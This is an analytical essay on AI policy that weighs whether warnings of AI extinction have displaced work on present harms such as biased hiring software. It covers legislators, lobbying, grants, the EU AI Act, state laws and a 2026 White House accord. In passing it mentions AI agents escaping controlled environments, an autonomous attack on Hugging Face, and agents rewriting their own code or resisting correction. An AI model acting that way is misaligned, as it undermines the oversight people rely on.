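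Members of Congress who do speak about AI often mix safety and ethics concerns. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reproduces a news report of a House roundtable on 16 April. One Republican asked about fake pornographic images of real people, and a Democrat raised energy use and the use of AI in the war with Iran. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". None of them seems to have thought that one question ruled out the others.

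Rivalry with China can also lead policymakers to talk about AI safety. At a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi argued that no AI, American or Chinese, "should be released until we know it's safe". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports the remark and says such talk would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

After the Hugging Face attack, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about it, and Senator Bernie Sanders planned a briefing for colleagues from both parties on the dangers of AI, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Both men were already familiar with the subject, so the attack may have prompted them to act without changing their views.

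### Briefings from campaigners

Many safety advocates began visiting congressional offices around the time of the extinction statement. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash and hath discuss the 50 to 70 meetings Akash held in May and June 2023. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, has since made such meetings its main method.

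The group's best-documented work is in Britain. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes meetings she and her colleagues held with politicians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third of the politicians were in the House of Commons, about as many were in the House of Lords, and the rest were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates that 80 to 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mostly used chatbots for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

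One in three of the politicians ControlAI briefed agreed to support its campaign publicly, which meant acknowledging an extinction risk from AI and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems. This is better evidence of belief than a click, because a politician who signs a statement may have to defend it. But ControlAI, unlike Schiff and Schiff, had no control group. Politicians who agree to a 45-minute meeting about AI risk may be unusually receptive, and some may have held this view before the briefing. García Martínez also works for ControlAI, whose success she describes, though she acknowledges that politicians are polite and that praise after a meeting means little.

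One person who briefs politicians on AI risk starts by showing them who signed the 2023 extinction statement, rather than by arguing that AI could kill everyone. Some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Her account differs from the AI Impacts polls, in which the appeal to expert opinion did badly. Politicians may react differently because they need to justify their positions to others, and it is easier to point to a Nobel laureate than to explain how a neural network learns.

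A politician who relies on a list of names will probably believe whichever experts reach her first, and the list leaves out researchers who think the danger is imaginary. Some politicians objected that technology executives exaggerate the risk to attract investment. García Martínez answers them by pointing to scientists such as Hinton and to employees who gave up valuable shares to speak out.

ControlAI has kept expanding. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that she has doubled her number of meetings, and ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff in the United States since mid-2025. The group also helps ordinary people write to politicians. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that the group's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails and that 11 British MPs from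 three parties sponsored an amendment on catastrophic AI risk. These figures measure the group's effort and what supporters were willing to sign, but not how many politicians changed their minds.

British politicians have little help in checking what campaigners tell them. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems. The distraction hypothesis is more plausible for politicians than for the public, because a 45-minute meeting about extinction leaves a politician less time for issues such as biased welfare software. But several of the people García Martínez met, especially MPs, told her they often heard from technology companies about AI's benefits. If her visit replaced one of those meetings, it took no time away from the ethics community.

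### Staff, lobbyists and campaign money

Politicians have little time, so they rely heavily on their staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that has received money from the safety funder Coefficient Giving, places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics suspect that these specialists steer their offices towards focusing on catastrophic risk. The experiments in *Limits of Lobbying* give critics some reason for concern, because legislators accepted messages from a staffer that they discounted when they came from a lobbyist.

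A fellow who understands the technology can also help an office see through a company's sales pitch. Researchers could test what fellows do by comparing offices that received one with similar offices that asked for one and did not get one. If fellows narrow their employers' interests, offices should ask fewer questions about discrimination and surveillance at hearings after a fellow arrives.

Companies have an advantage over both communities because governments depend on them for information. Several of the national security specialists complained of this to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. One wrote that a lack of knowledge can make policymakers "overly reliant on industry claims", and others pointed out that the government cannot test the most advanced models itself. Wei, Ezell and their co-authors heard similar concerns when they interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting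 as a way the industry gains influence, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned its hold over academic research. These are the experts' concerns, and the interviews did not measure how often companies succeed.

Some politicians are more open to companies than others. When Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them about AI, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. Republicans also gave more weight to the public, while Democrats gave more weight to academics, the federal government and international bodies. A civil rights group and a trade association could therefore give equally good testimony at the same hearing and each convince only the party that already trusted it.

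Speakers at the House roundtable in April included company executives, academics and people from policy organisations. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told members that he did not expect AI to kill everyone, but he still wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Spencer Overton, a law professor, told members that constituents were relying on politicians, not companies, for protection. Members could have heard a different account of AI if the organisers had invited a warehouse worker or someone police had arrested because of a false match.

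Campaign money can affect what politicians do without affecting what they think. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. A legislator who fears that such a fund will pay for her opponent's advertisements may vote against a bill she believes in. Votes are therefore an imperfect measure of belief, and researchers who want to know what politicians think about AI risk would do better to ask them in confidence.

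Policymakers have also begun to consult AI itself. In a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, 27 per cent said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*. The figure was 30 per cent for Republicans and 23 per cent for Democrats. Overall, AI was about as common a source as experts and web searches. The survey covers AI use on any subject, so it does not show what respondents think about AI risk.

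An aide who asks a chatbot whether the government should regulate AI companies is consulting a product of one of those companies. The answer may be fair, but the aide can't easily tell. Outsiders could check by asking models from several companies the same questions about extinction, discrimination and liability, and comparing the answers with what each company tells legislators.

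## Whether laws and budgets have favoured one set of risks over the other

The laws that politicians pass matter more to a rejected job applicant than what politicians believe about AI. If warnings about extinction displace work on present harms, one would expect legislators to drop bills on discrimination or surveillance, governments to narrow the mandates of bodies that once covered both kinds of risk, and funders to move money from research on present harms to research on extinction.

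All of this has happened somewhere since 2023. Showing that the warnings caused it is much harder, because nobody can observe the same years without them. Suppose a legislature passed two laws a year on biased software before 2023 and three a year afterwards. The warnings could still have displaced some laws, because ChatGPT might have led to five a year if nobody had mentioned extinction. Nor would a fall from two to one prove displacement if a new governor had promised to cut regulation. The evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from the reasons officials gave and from whether rules on catastrophic risk advanced while rules on present harms were cut back.

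### Federal policy before the extinction warnings

Ethics was already a secondary concern in Washington years before the extinction statement. For *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) read 63 AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages, that the US government had collected. He labelled the paragraphs by their problems, solutions and framing.

| Framing | Documents that use it | Documents in which it is the most frequent |
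|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

Almost every document mentioned ethics, but often in the introduction or mission statement and much less in the detailed proposals. Officials also tended to value ethics as a means to other ends. They wanted people to trust AI and therefore adopt it, and the Department of Homeland Security hoped that trust would protect it from "reputational impacts". Bias came up in 41 documents, but bias, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and value alignment together made up only about 16 per cent of the problems mentioned. The documents hardly mentioned wrongful arrests and other scandals.

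Schiff did all the labelling himself, so nobody checked his judgement, but a few borderline paragraphs can't account for much of a lead of 40 documents to 12. He also found almost no warnings from famous people such as Musk and Stephen Hawking. Innovation kept ethics in second place in those years. Critics may still be right about what has happened since 2023, but federal policy did not put present harms first in any earlier period.

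### An early test of displacement

In late 2023 an AI governance researcher published a test of the distraction hypothesis on an online forum, complaining that people on both sides kept asserting an answer without looking for evidence. The researcher, whose own work was closer to the safety community, examined policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism, and concluded that attention to extinction had not so far reduced either attention to present harms or funding to address them.

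On policy, the test relied mainly on an executive order that President Biden had signed that October, and on bills in Congress about workers' rights, privacy and deepfakes (fake images or recordings of real people). Introducing a bill takes much less effort than passing one. Two years later, Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* that states had passed hundreds of AI laws, including some on child safety and biased algorithms, while Congress had been largely inactive.

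Congress made it a crime in 2025 to publish sexual deepfakes without consent, and in January 2026 the Senate passed a bill to let victims sue. A bill against deceptive AI content in elections had been introduced but had not advanced by August, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). No comparable measure on extinction risk became law in those years, so Congress has, if anything, done more about one present harm, sexual deepfakes.

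The researcher estimated how searches for 14 topics, people and organisations from AI ethics changed when interest in extinction rose, controlling for general interest in AI. Searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League rose, searches for copyright and "AI ethics" fell, and the other ten changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The forum post describes copyright as the only present harm that may have lost interest, although the estimate for "AI ethics" is also clearly below zero.

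These estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is doubtful. A journalist who covered the extinction statement might well ask Bender for a reply, and readers would then look her up without becoming more interested in biased software. In the later search data that Trippenbach and his colleagues collected, one teenager's death prompted more searches than two years of extinction warnings, which is at least consistent with the researcher's conclusion.

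Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of coverage of extinction warnings in spring 2023. Part of their fame came from opposing the warnings, so this shows that critics received attention, but not that issues such as hiring software did. The count would be hard to repeat now because many academics have left the platform.

Grants are a better indicator because they pay for the work itself. The researcher listed awards from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of the main funders of AI ethics groups. The table spreads each grant evenly over the years it was meant to last.

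| Funder and recipient | Grant of 2021, per year | Grant of 2023, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.11 million | $0.44 million |
| Ford to DAIR | $0.33 million | $0.55 million |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.10 million | $0.18 million |

MacArthur had also given DAIR $1 million over two years in 2021, and no renewal appears on the list, so DAIR's position is less clear. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the extinction statement. But later pledges were much larger. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, and in October 2025 an overlapping group announced Humanity AI, a $500 million programme over five years. It covers education and the arts as well as work and democracy, so ethics researchers will get only part of the money.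 The foundations might have given more if nobody had talked about extinction, but they did not stop funding work on present harms.

Governments have been less even-handed. In 2023 British ministers gave £100 million to a taskforce on the most advanced models and £31 million to a university consortium on responsible AI. Ministers clearly favoured the taskforce, but both sums were new money, so neither community lost funding.

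Researchers studying the present harms of AI lost funding in the United States. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began to cancel grants for work on diversity and misinformation, including some on AI. The agency said the grants no longer fitted its priorities under President Trump, and the decision was unrelated to concerns about human extinction from AI.

The fifth indicator was a comparison with environmentalism, where worry about climate change might have drawn attention away from air pollution. Air pollution in rich countries fell anyway. The researcher admitted that this could have happened even if climate change had been a distraction, so the comparison adds little evidence.

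### The 2023 executive order and its repeal

Biden's order is the best example of both concerns advancing together. The order required developers to report their safety tests to the government for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Biden also told agencies to tackle discrimination by software in housing, public benefits and criminal justice. Buolamwini, who had complained that month that extinction warnings were diverting "legislative attention", called the order "quite comprehensive".

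Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended both its reporting rule and its work on discrimination. In March *WIRED* reported that the government had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute, and had added economic competitiveness as a goal. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government dropped "safety" along with "fairness", which suggests that safety had not been winning at the expense of ethics.

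### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI, most of which involved present harms. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out. A group of members of the European Parliament answered the 2023 pause letter with their own, in which they doubted its more alarming claims but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention.

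The final Act of 2024 contains three main sets of rules:

- It bans some practices, such as emotion recognition in workplaces.
- It puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses, including software for hiring, credit and policing.
- It requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risk" from the most capable models, which it generally takes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations.

Catastrophic risk therefore entered the law without displacing other risks. Discrimination was demoted later, when experts drafted a code of practice to explain what developers should do about systemic risk. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The final code of July 2025 requires every signatory to assess the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must consider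 for themselves whether any other risk, including discrimination, is serious enough to add.

One defence of the shorter list is that discrimination mostly arises when somebody uses a model to make a decision, which the Act's high-risk rules cover. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules, citing the burden on business and the late arrival of technical standards. In May 2026 EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay implementation of the Act, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*. A woman whom a biased program rejects for a job therefore has less protection for now than the code's drafters could have assumed. The duties for general-purpose models, by contrast, have applied since August 2025.

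### The Bletchley summit and the institutes that followed

Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. More than 100 trade unions and campaign groups had objected in an open letter that the organisers had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI and had concentrated on remote dangers. The programme partly supports this criticism, since three of its four discussions about risks dealt with subjects close to existential risk, leaving one to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality.

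The summit's organisers said beforehand that they did not mean to minimise bias or job losses, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle better. This argument has some merit, because an escaped AI agent can cross a border in a second, while each country has its own law on hiring. But the same hiring software is sold in many countries, and companies also hire people in many countries to clean up its training data. The 28 countries at the summit did mention fairness, privacy and bias in their joint declaration, but this committed them to very little.

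At the summit the British government also announced its AI Safety Institute, whose early plans included research on AI's effects on society. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This did narrow the institute's mandate at the expense of present harms, but ministers also dropped the word "safety" and presented the change as part of a plan for economic growth. Despite the new name, the institute has continued to study loss of control, the safety community's main subject.

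The summit also led to Bengio's International AI Safety Report. The first full edition, of January 2025, has a section on bias and others on privacy, copyright, the environment and market concentration. The second edition, of February 2026, narrowed its scope to emerging risks from the most capable systems. It has no separate section on bias or privacy, though it kept sections on jobs and human autonomy. Some people complain that the report neglects bias, which is wrong about the first edition but fairer about the second.

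### A discrimination law and a frontier law

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI discrimination in May 2024, a year after the extinction statement. The law would have required businesses that used AI in "consequential decisions" about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters to assess the AI's impact beforehand, run a programme to manage the risks and tell the people affected, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement*. Companies and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the law, immediately complained that it went too far. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026.

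Colorado's AI law never took effect. Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block it, and the federal government joined the lawsuit on 24 April, the first time it had intervened in a challenge to a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. On policy, the department said that success in "the AI race" depends on removing barriers to innovation, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

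On 14 May Polis signed a replacement. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both versions, called the first "pretty aggressive". The new law drops the compulsory impact assessments but requires companies to tell people when they use automated technology in a consequential decision, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days and, in some circumstances, offer a correction or a human review. National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

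That matters a good deal for discrimination. Suppose a program rejects 60 per cent of qualified women and 40 per cent of qualified men. A woman who gets a notice, an explanation and a second look at her application still cannot see the difference, because finding it requires comparing the results for all applicants. The old law would have required the employer to look for it. According to Mondaq, many businesses will still check for such differences to protect themselves in court. Mondaq also notes that the new law covers more banks and healthcare companies and stops developers from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination.

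Privacy bills did worse in Colorado, where legislators considered three bills in 2026 to restrict police access to data that could identify people, including location records from number plate readers, and postponed all three indefinitely, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, instead deals with the most capable models. It will require the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Before signing, Hochul negotiated the maximum fine for a first violation down from $10 million to $1 million. The safety community's law was therefore weakened too, but unlike Colorado's, it kept its central duty.

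New York's RAISE Act applies to a handful of very rich companies and imposes costs on hardly anyone outside the AI industry. Colorado's law would have applied to thousands of employers, landlords and hospitals, each with a reason to complain. That is a simpler explanation for the laws' different outcomes than legislators caring more about catastrophe.

### The White House accord and the Sanders–Casar bill

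After the agent incidents of summer 2026, catastrophic risk moved up the federal agenda. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. By the end of the month there were two very different responses.

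Trump's was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, the voluntary standards that Gebru called regulatory capture. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection:

1. Controls inside each company monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
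2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to prevent their models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. That account does not include discrimination, surveillance or jobs among the risks. In July 2023, leading AI companies had promised the Biden White House that they would research bias and privacy as well as work on risks from weapons of mass destruction, according to the Longterm Wiki. Over three years, the voluntary promises have become more detailed about catastrophe and no longer cover bias.

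The safety community did not get much either. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. An executive order had already ruled out compulsory licensing of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

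The other response came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who announced a bill on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. A company that broke the ban could be dissolved, and a person could face up to 20 years in prison. The Standard reports that the House version generally covers models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act, and would stop developers from even fine-tuning them during the pause.

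Every duty that the summary gives the new department concerns dangerous capabilities, such as evading a shutdown command or attacking computers without permission. None would protect someone from a biased hiring program. The bill addresses the safety community's concerns, though its sponsors are progressives, whom one might expect to side with the ethics community.

Sanders was still addressing present harms, though. In March he had introduced a bill to halt data centre construction until Congress passed national rules on safety, jobs, utility costs, pollution and labour standards, according to LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026). The official summary, *Section by Section* (2026), shows that the bill's findings quote both Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" and his forecast that AI and robots will replace all jobs. In June Sanders proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest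 AI companies to pay for a public wealth fund.

So the superintelligence bill added to Sanders's programme, even if it took some of his time. None of these proposals has become law, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the September bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. California has gone further than Washington. In September, Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

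### Displacement, reinforcement or a common rival

These cases fit three explanations to different degrees. The first is that one concern displaces the other. The second is that each helps the other by making AI a political issue. The third is that governments put economic growth, military strength and a lead over China ahead of both.

Displacement best explains what happened inside specialised bodies. In the EU's code of practice, the British institute and the International AI Safety Report, bias lost its place on the list of risks, while loss of control stayed. These bodies have limited staff and pages, so they come closer than legislatures do to the fixed budget that the distraction hypothesis requires. But people who shorten a list usually have another possible reason, such as a division of labour with other bodies, and the drafters' own records would be needed to establish why bias was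 removed.

The evidence that the two causes help each other comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, when Biden's executive order, the AI Act and Colorado's first AI law were all adopted while warnings of extinction from AI were in the news. This counts against the view that the warnings had used up legislators' attention. A small student survey of 82 people also suggests that the causes help each other, since those who first answered questions about AI safety were somewhat more supportive of policies against bias. But the rise of ChatGPT in the same years could have helped both causes without either helping the other.

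Since January 2025, competitiveness has explained US policy better than concern about either set of risks. Trump revoked the rules on both kinds of risk together, and the White House's 2026 policy framework would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). A broad federal override could affect both Colorado's law and New York's. Congress has resisted the idea. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against stopping states from enforcing their AI laws, and Lima-Strong reports that many senators were worried about child safety and copyright, which are present harms.

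A focus on competitiveness and security can, however, hurt the AI ethics community more than the AI safety community. Safety researchers who worry about agents that break into computers, or about models that help to make a virus, can take those worries to a defence ministry, where officials have no need to care about a program used in hiring. Although Trump opposes most regulation of AI, in June 2026 he created a voluntary process for companies to share advanced models with the government before release. A bipartisan draft bill from the same month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), opens with a title on governing the most advanced models. The AI ethics community can therefore lose ground relative to the safety community even when extinction warnings have taken nothing from it.

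Lawmakers have still acted against some present harms, mostly those whose victims both parties want to protect, such as women and children depicted in fake pornography. Efforts against discrimination, which already divided the parties before the extinction statement, have fared worst. Colorado's discrimination law met opposition over diversity and the cost to business, which would have been controversial even without Hinton's or Yudkowsky's warnings about extinction.

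A fairer comparison will be possible after 1 January 2027, when Colorado's new law and New York's RAISE Act both take effect (AI Law Tracker's *Know Your AI Compliance Status* gives the date for the RAISE Act). Each state will have to decide how many investigators to hire and which companies to pursue, and those decisions will appear in public budgets and court records.

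## Proposals for joining the two research communities

Experts drafted both the EU's code of practice and the International AI Safety Report, and both documents gave less space to bias over time. Roytburg and Miller argue that policy documents are one-sided partly because the researchers who advise governments work in separate groups. They cite UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics as an example of the opposite imbalance. It offers detailed guidance on fairness but few technical ways to achieve it, and does not address catastrophe.

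Researchers have proposed ways to bring the AI safety and AI ethics communities together since at least 2018. They disagree about what keeps the communities apart: vague concepts, a narrow definition of safety, separate institutions or the way people argue.

### Clearer concepts

In 2018 Seth Baum proposed reconciling what he called presentists, who want attention on existing AI, with futurists, who want it on AI that could transform the world. A year later Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed bridging near-term and long-term concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, discuss both proposals but object to the distinction behind them. "Near-term" can refer to AI systems that exist now or to effects people will feel soon, and writers often switch between the two meanings.

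This confusion can lead people to answer arguments that nobody made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether working on the danger was important yet and whether such work could achieve anything.

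One proposal replaces the labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics" with four dimensions, each a matter of degree. The table compares the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack with an imaginary study that follows 20,000 job applicants for 15 years to find out whether people whom a hiring program rejects early in their careers earn less later.

| Dimension | Study of hiring software | Investigation of the attack |
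|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: how advanced is the AI? | Ordinary software already in use | Agents that already exist |
| Impacts: how far ahead are the effects? | Up to 15 years | Immediate |
| Certainty: how well do people understand the problem? | Errors are easy to measure now, but their lasting effects are not | The break-in certainly happened, but some of the agents' motives are unclear |
| Extremity: how large is the harm? | Lower earnings for many people | Small this time, but perhaps very large with more capable agents |

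An ethics project can look further ahead than a safety project, although people usually call ethics near-term and safety long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that these labels lead researchers to neglect long-term ethics questions, such as how today's software might make inequality permanent. They also want more work on how AI will affect particular industries in the next 5 to 10 years.

Prunkl and Whittlestone ask researchers to specify which of the four dimensions they mean, state their assumptions and find out why others have different priorities. This takes little effort, but few people seem to have taken the advice. In 2024, Bristow and colleagues still listed "near term" and "long term" among the common names for the two camps. A funder with one grant also cannot determine from the four dimensions which project to choose. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that much of the conflict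 comes from having to choose between problems that are certain and problems that are extreme.

A 2023 proposal applies companies' risk management methods to AI. A chemical company, for example, may face spills this year and a threat to its whole business over decades. Its managers can place each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A grid for AI could include both harm from biased software, which would be rated very likely, and extinction, which would be rated unlikely but higher in impact, so nobody would have to deny either risk.

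The same proposal separates the size of a risk from the politics of discussing it. A critic could then accept that extinction has a small probability and still object that warnings about it help AI companies. This distinction would have made the 2023 exchanges clearer, since critics often made both kinds of argument at once.

But a grid is too coarse to capture the main disagreement. A 1 per cent chance of extinction and a one-in-a-million chance could both go in the "unlikely" row, though the first means 10,000 times as many expected deaths. The chemical company's managers can also divide one budget among its risks, while the two research communities have no common management. The proposers concede that Bender and Gebru would probably refuse to work on a grid with people whose ideology they consider dangerous.

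### A wider definition of safety

Other researchers object to defining AI safety as the prevention of extinction. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, July 2023), Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's science office, complained that AI companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products while reportedly investing heavily in safety research. They called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, a medical chatbot might pass every laboratory test but harm patients in a hospital where nurses have no time to check its advice.

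That November Lazar helped to organise a two-day workshop at Stanford on this approach. Safety researchers talked there with people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (Stanford HAI, 2024). The Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, reports that much safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, and that the role they should play is still an open question. Lazar took the workshop as proof that integrating technical work with other expertise is the best hope for setting goals such as "safety". But he was judging an event he had helped to organise, and good discussion there does not show that the participants went on to work together. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* has since built on Lazar and Nelson's article by listing topics that could interest both communities.

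Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tried to show that a broader field of AI safety already exists. They fear that tying AI safety to extinction excludes researchers who come to the field for other reasons and misleads the public about what it does. They also think this framing could make people who doubt the risk of extinction resist safety measures in general.

On 1 November 2023, the researchers searched two databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers with a term for AI and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. The search also required a word connected with designing, training, running or retiring a system. It returned 2,666 papers, and the researchers found another 117 by tracing citations from 11 influential papers. They removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only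 to one narrow use. That left 383 papers, about one in seven.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the AI safety papers they reviewed into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled photographs that make an image classifier unreliable. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, such as agents rewriting their own code or resisting correction. This group also included a few papers on superintelligence. The two researchers conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of safety engineering in fields such as aviation.

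The review's method favours this conclusion. "Robust" is an everyday word in machine learning, so the search would pick up many ordinary engineering papers. The search also left out forums such as LessWrong and most preprints, where people who worry about extinction often publish, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. And because "fair", "bias" and "discrimination" were not search terms, a paper on biased hiring software would have turned up only if it also used a word like "safe". The review is good evidence that many engineers work on safety without thinking about extinction, but weaker evidence that the ethics community belongs to the same field.

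*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds for including the AI ethics community in AI safety. It defines AI safety as all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy, and argues that each effort should be judged on its merits.

This wide definition has opponents with very different politics. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who sees a "purposeful confusion of terms" that benefits people preoccupied with diversity. He thinks it is absurd to treat human extinction and unrepresentative AI images as the same kind of problem. A supporter of the wide definition could answer that one field can cover problems of very different severity without confusing them, as medicine does with cancer and acne.

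The objection from the ethics side is harder to answer. In a speech on 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris used "AI safety" to cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, notes in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) that many people applauded her for mentioning current harms, but that she still tied policymaking to "safe AI". One reason to share his unease is that some systems do harm by working perfectly. A face recognition program that never makes a mistake could help a government track protesters, and the word "unsafe" would not describe what is wrong with it.

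Governments can also abandon a wide definition at any time, as British ministers did in 2025 when they narrowed their AI institute's work to security.

### Shared tests, methods and conferences

Roytburg and Miller found that researchers mostly write papers with people who share their focus on safety or ethics. They blame much of this on separate conferences, funders and university departments, and recommend shared benchmarks, combined methods and joint venues.

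A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. Safety researchers often test whether someone can trick a model into giving dangerous help, which they call jailbreaking, while ethics researchers check whether it treats groups of people differently. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that requires a model to do well on both. Suppose testers send two chatbots some disguised requests for dangerous help, and some harmless requests in two dialects of English:

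| Requests refused | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless, first dialect | 4% | 6% |
| Harmless, second dialect | 19% | 7% |

Chatbot A would score higher on a jailbreaking test, and Chatbot B would score higher on a fairness test. If a shared benchmark required a model to refuse 95 per cent of dangerous requests and allowed a gap of at most 3 points between dialects, only B would pass. If it required 98 per cent, neither would. Someone still has to choose the pass marks, and a researcher who fears that one dangerous answer could start a pandemic will set a higher one for refusals. But with a shared benchmark, both communities would at least be discussing the same numbers.

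Each community's methods could also help the other. Safety researchers have developed ways to examine what happens inside a model, and ethics researchers could use these to find out why it treats people unequally. When safety researchers decide which human values a system should serve, they could involve the people it affects, as the ethics community does.

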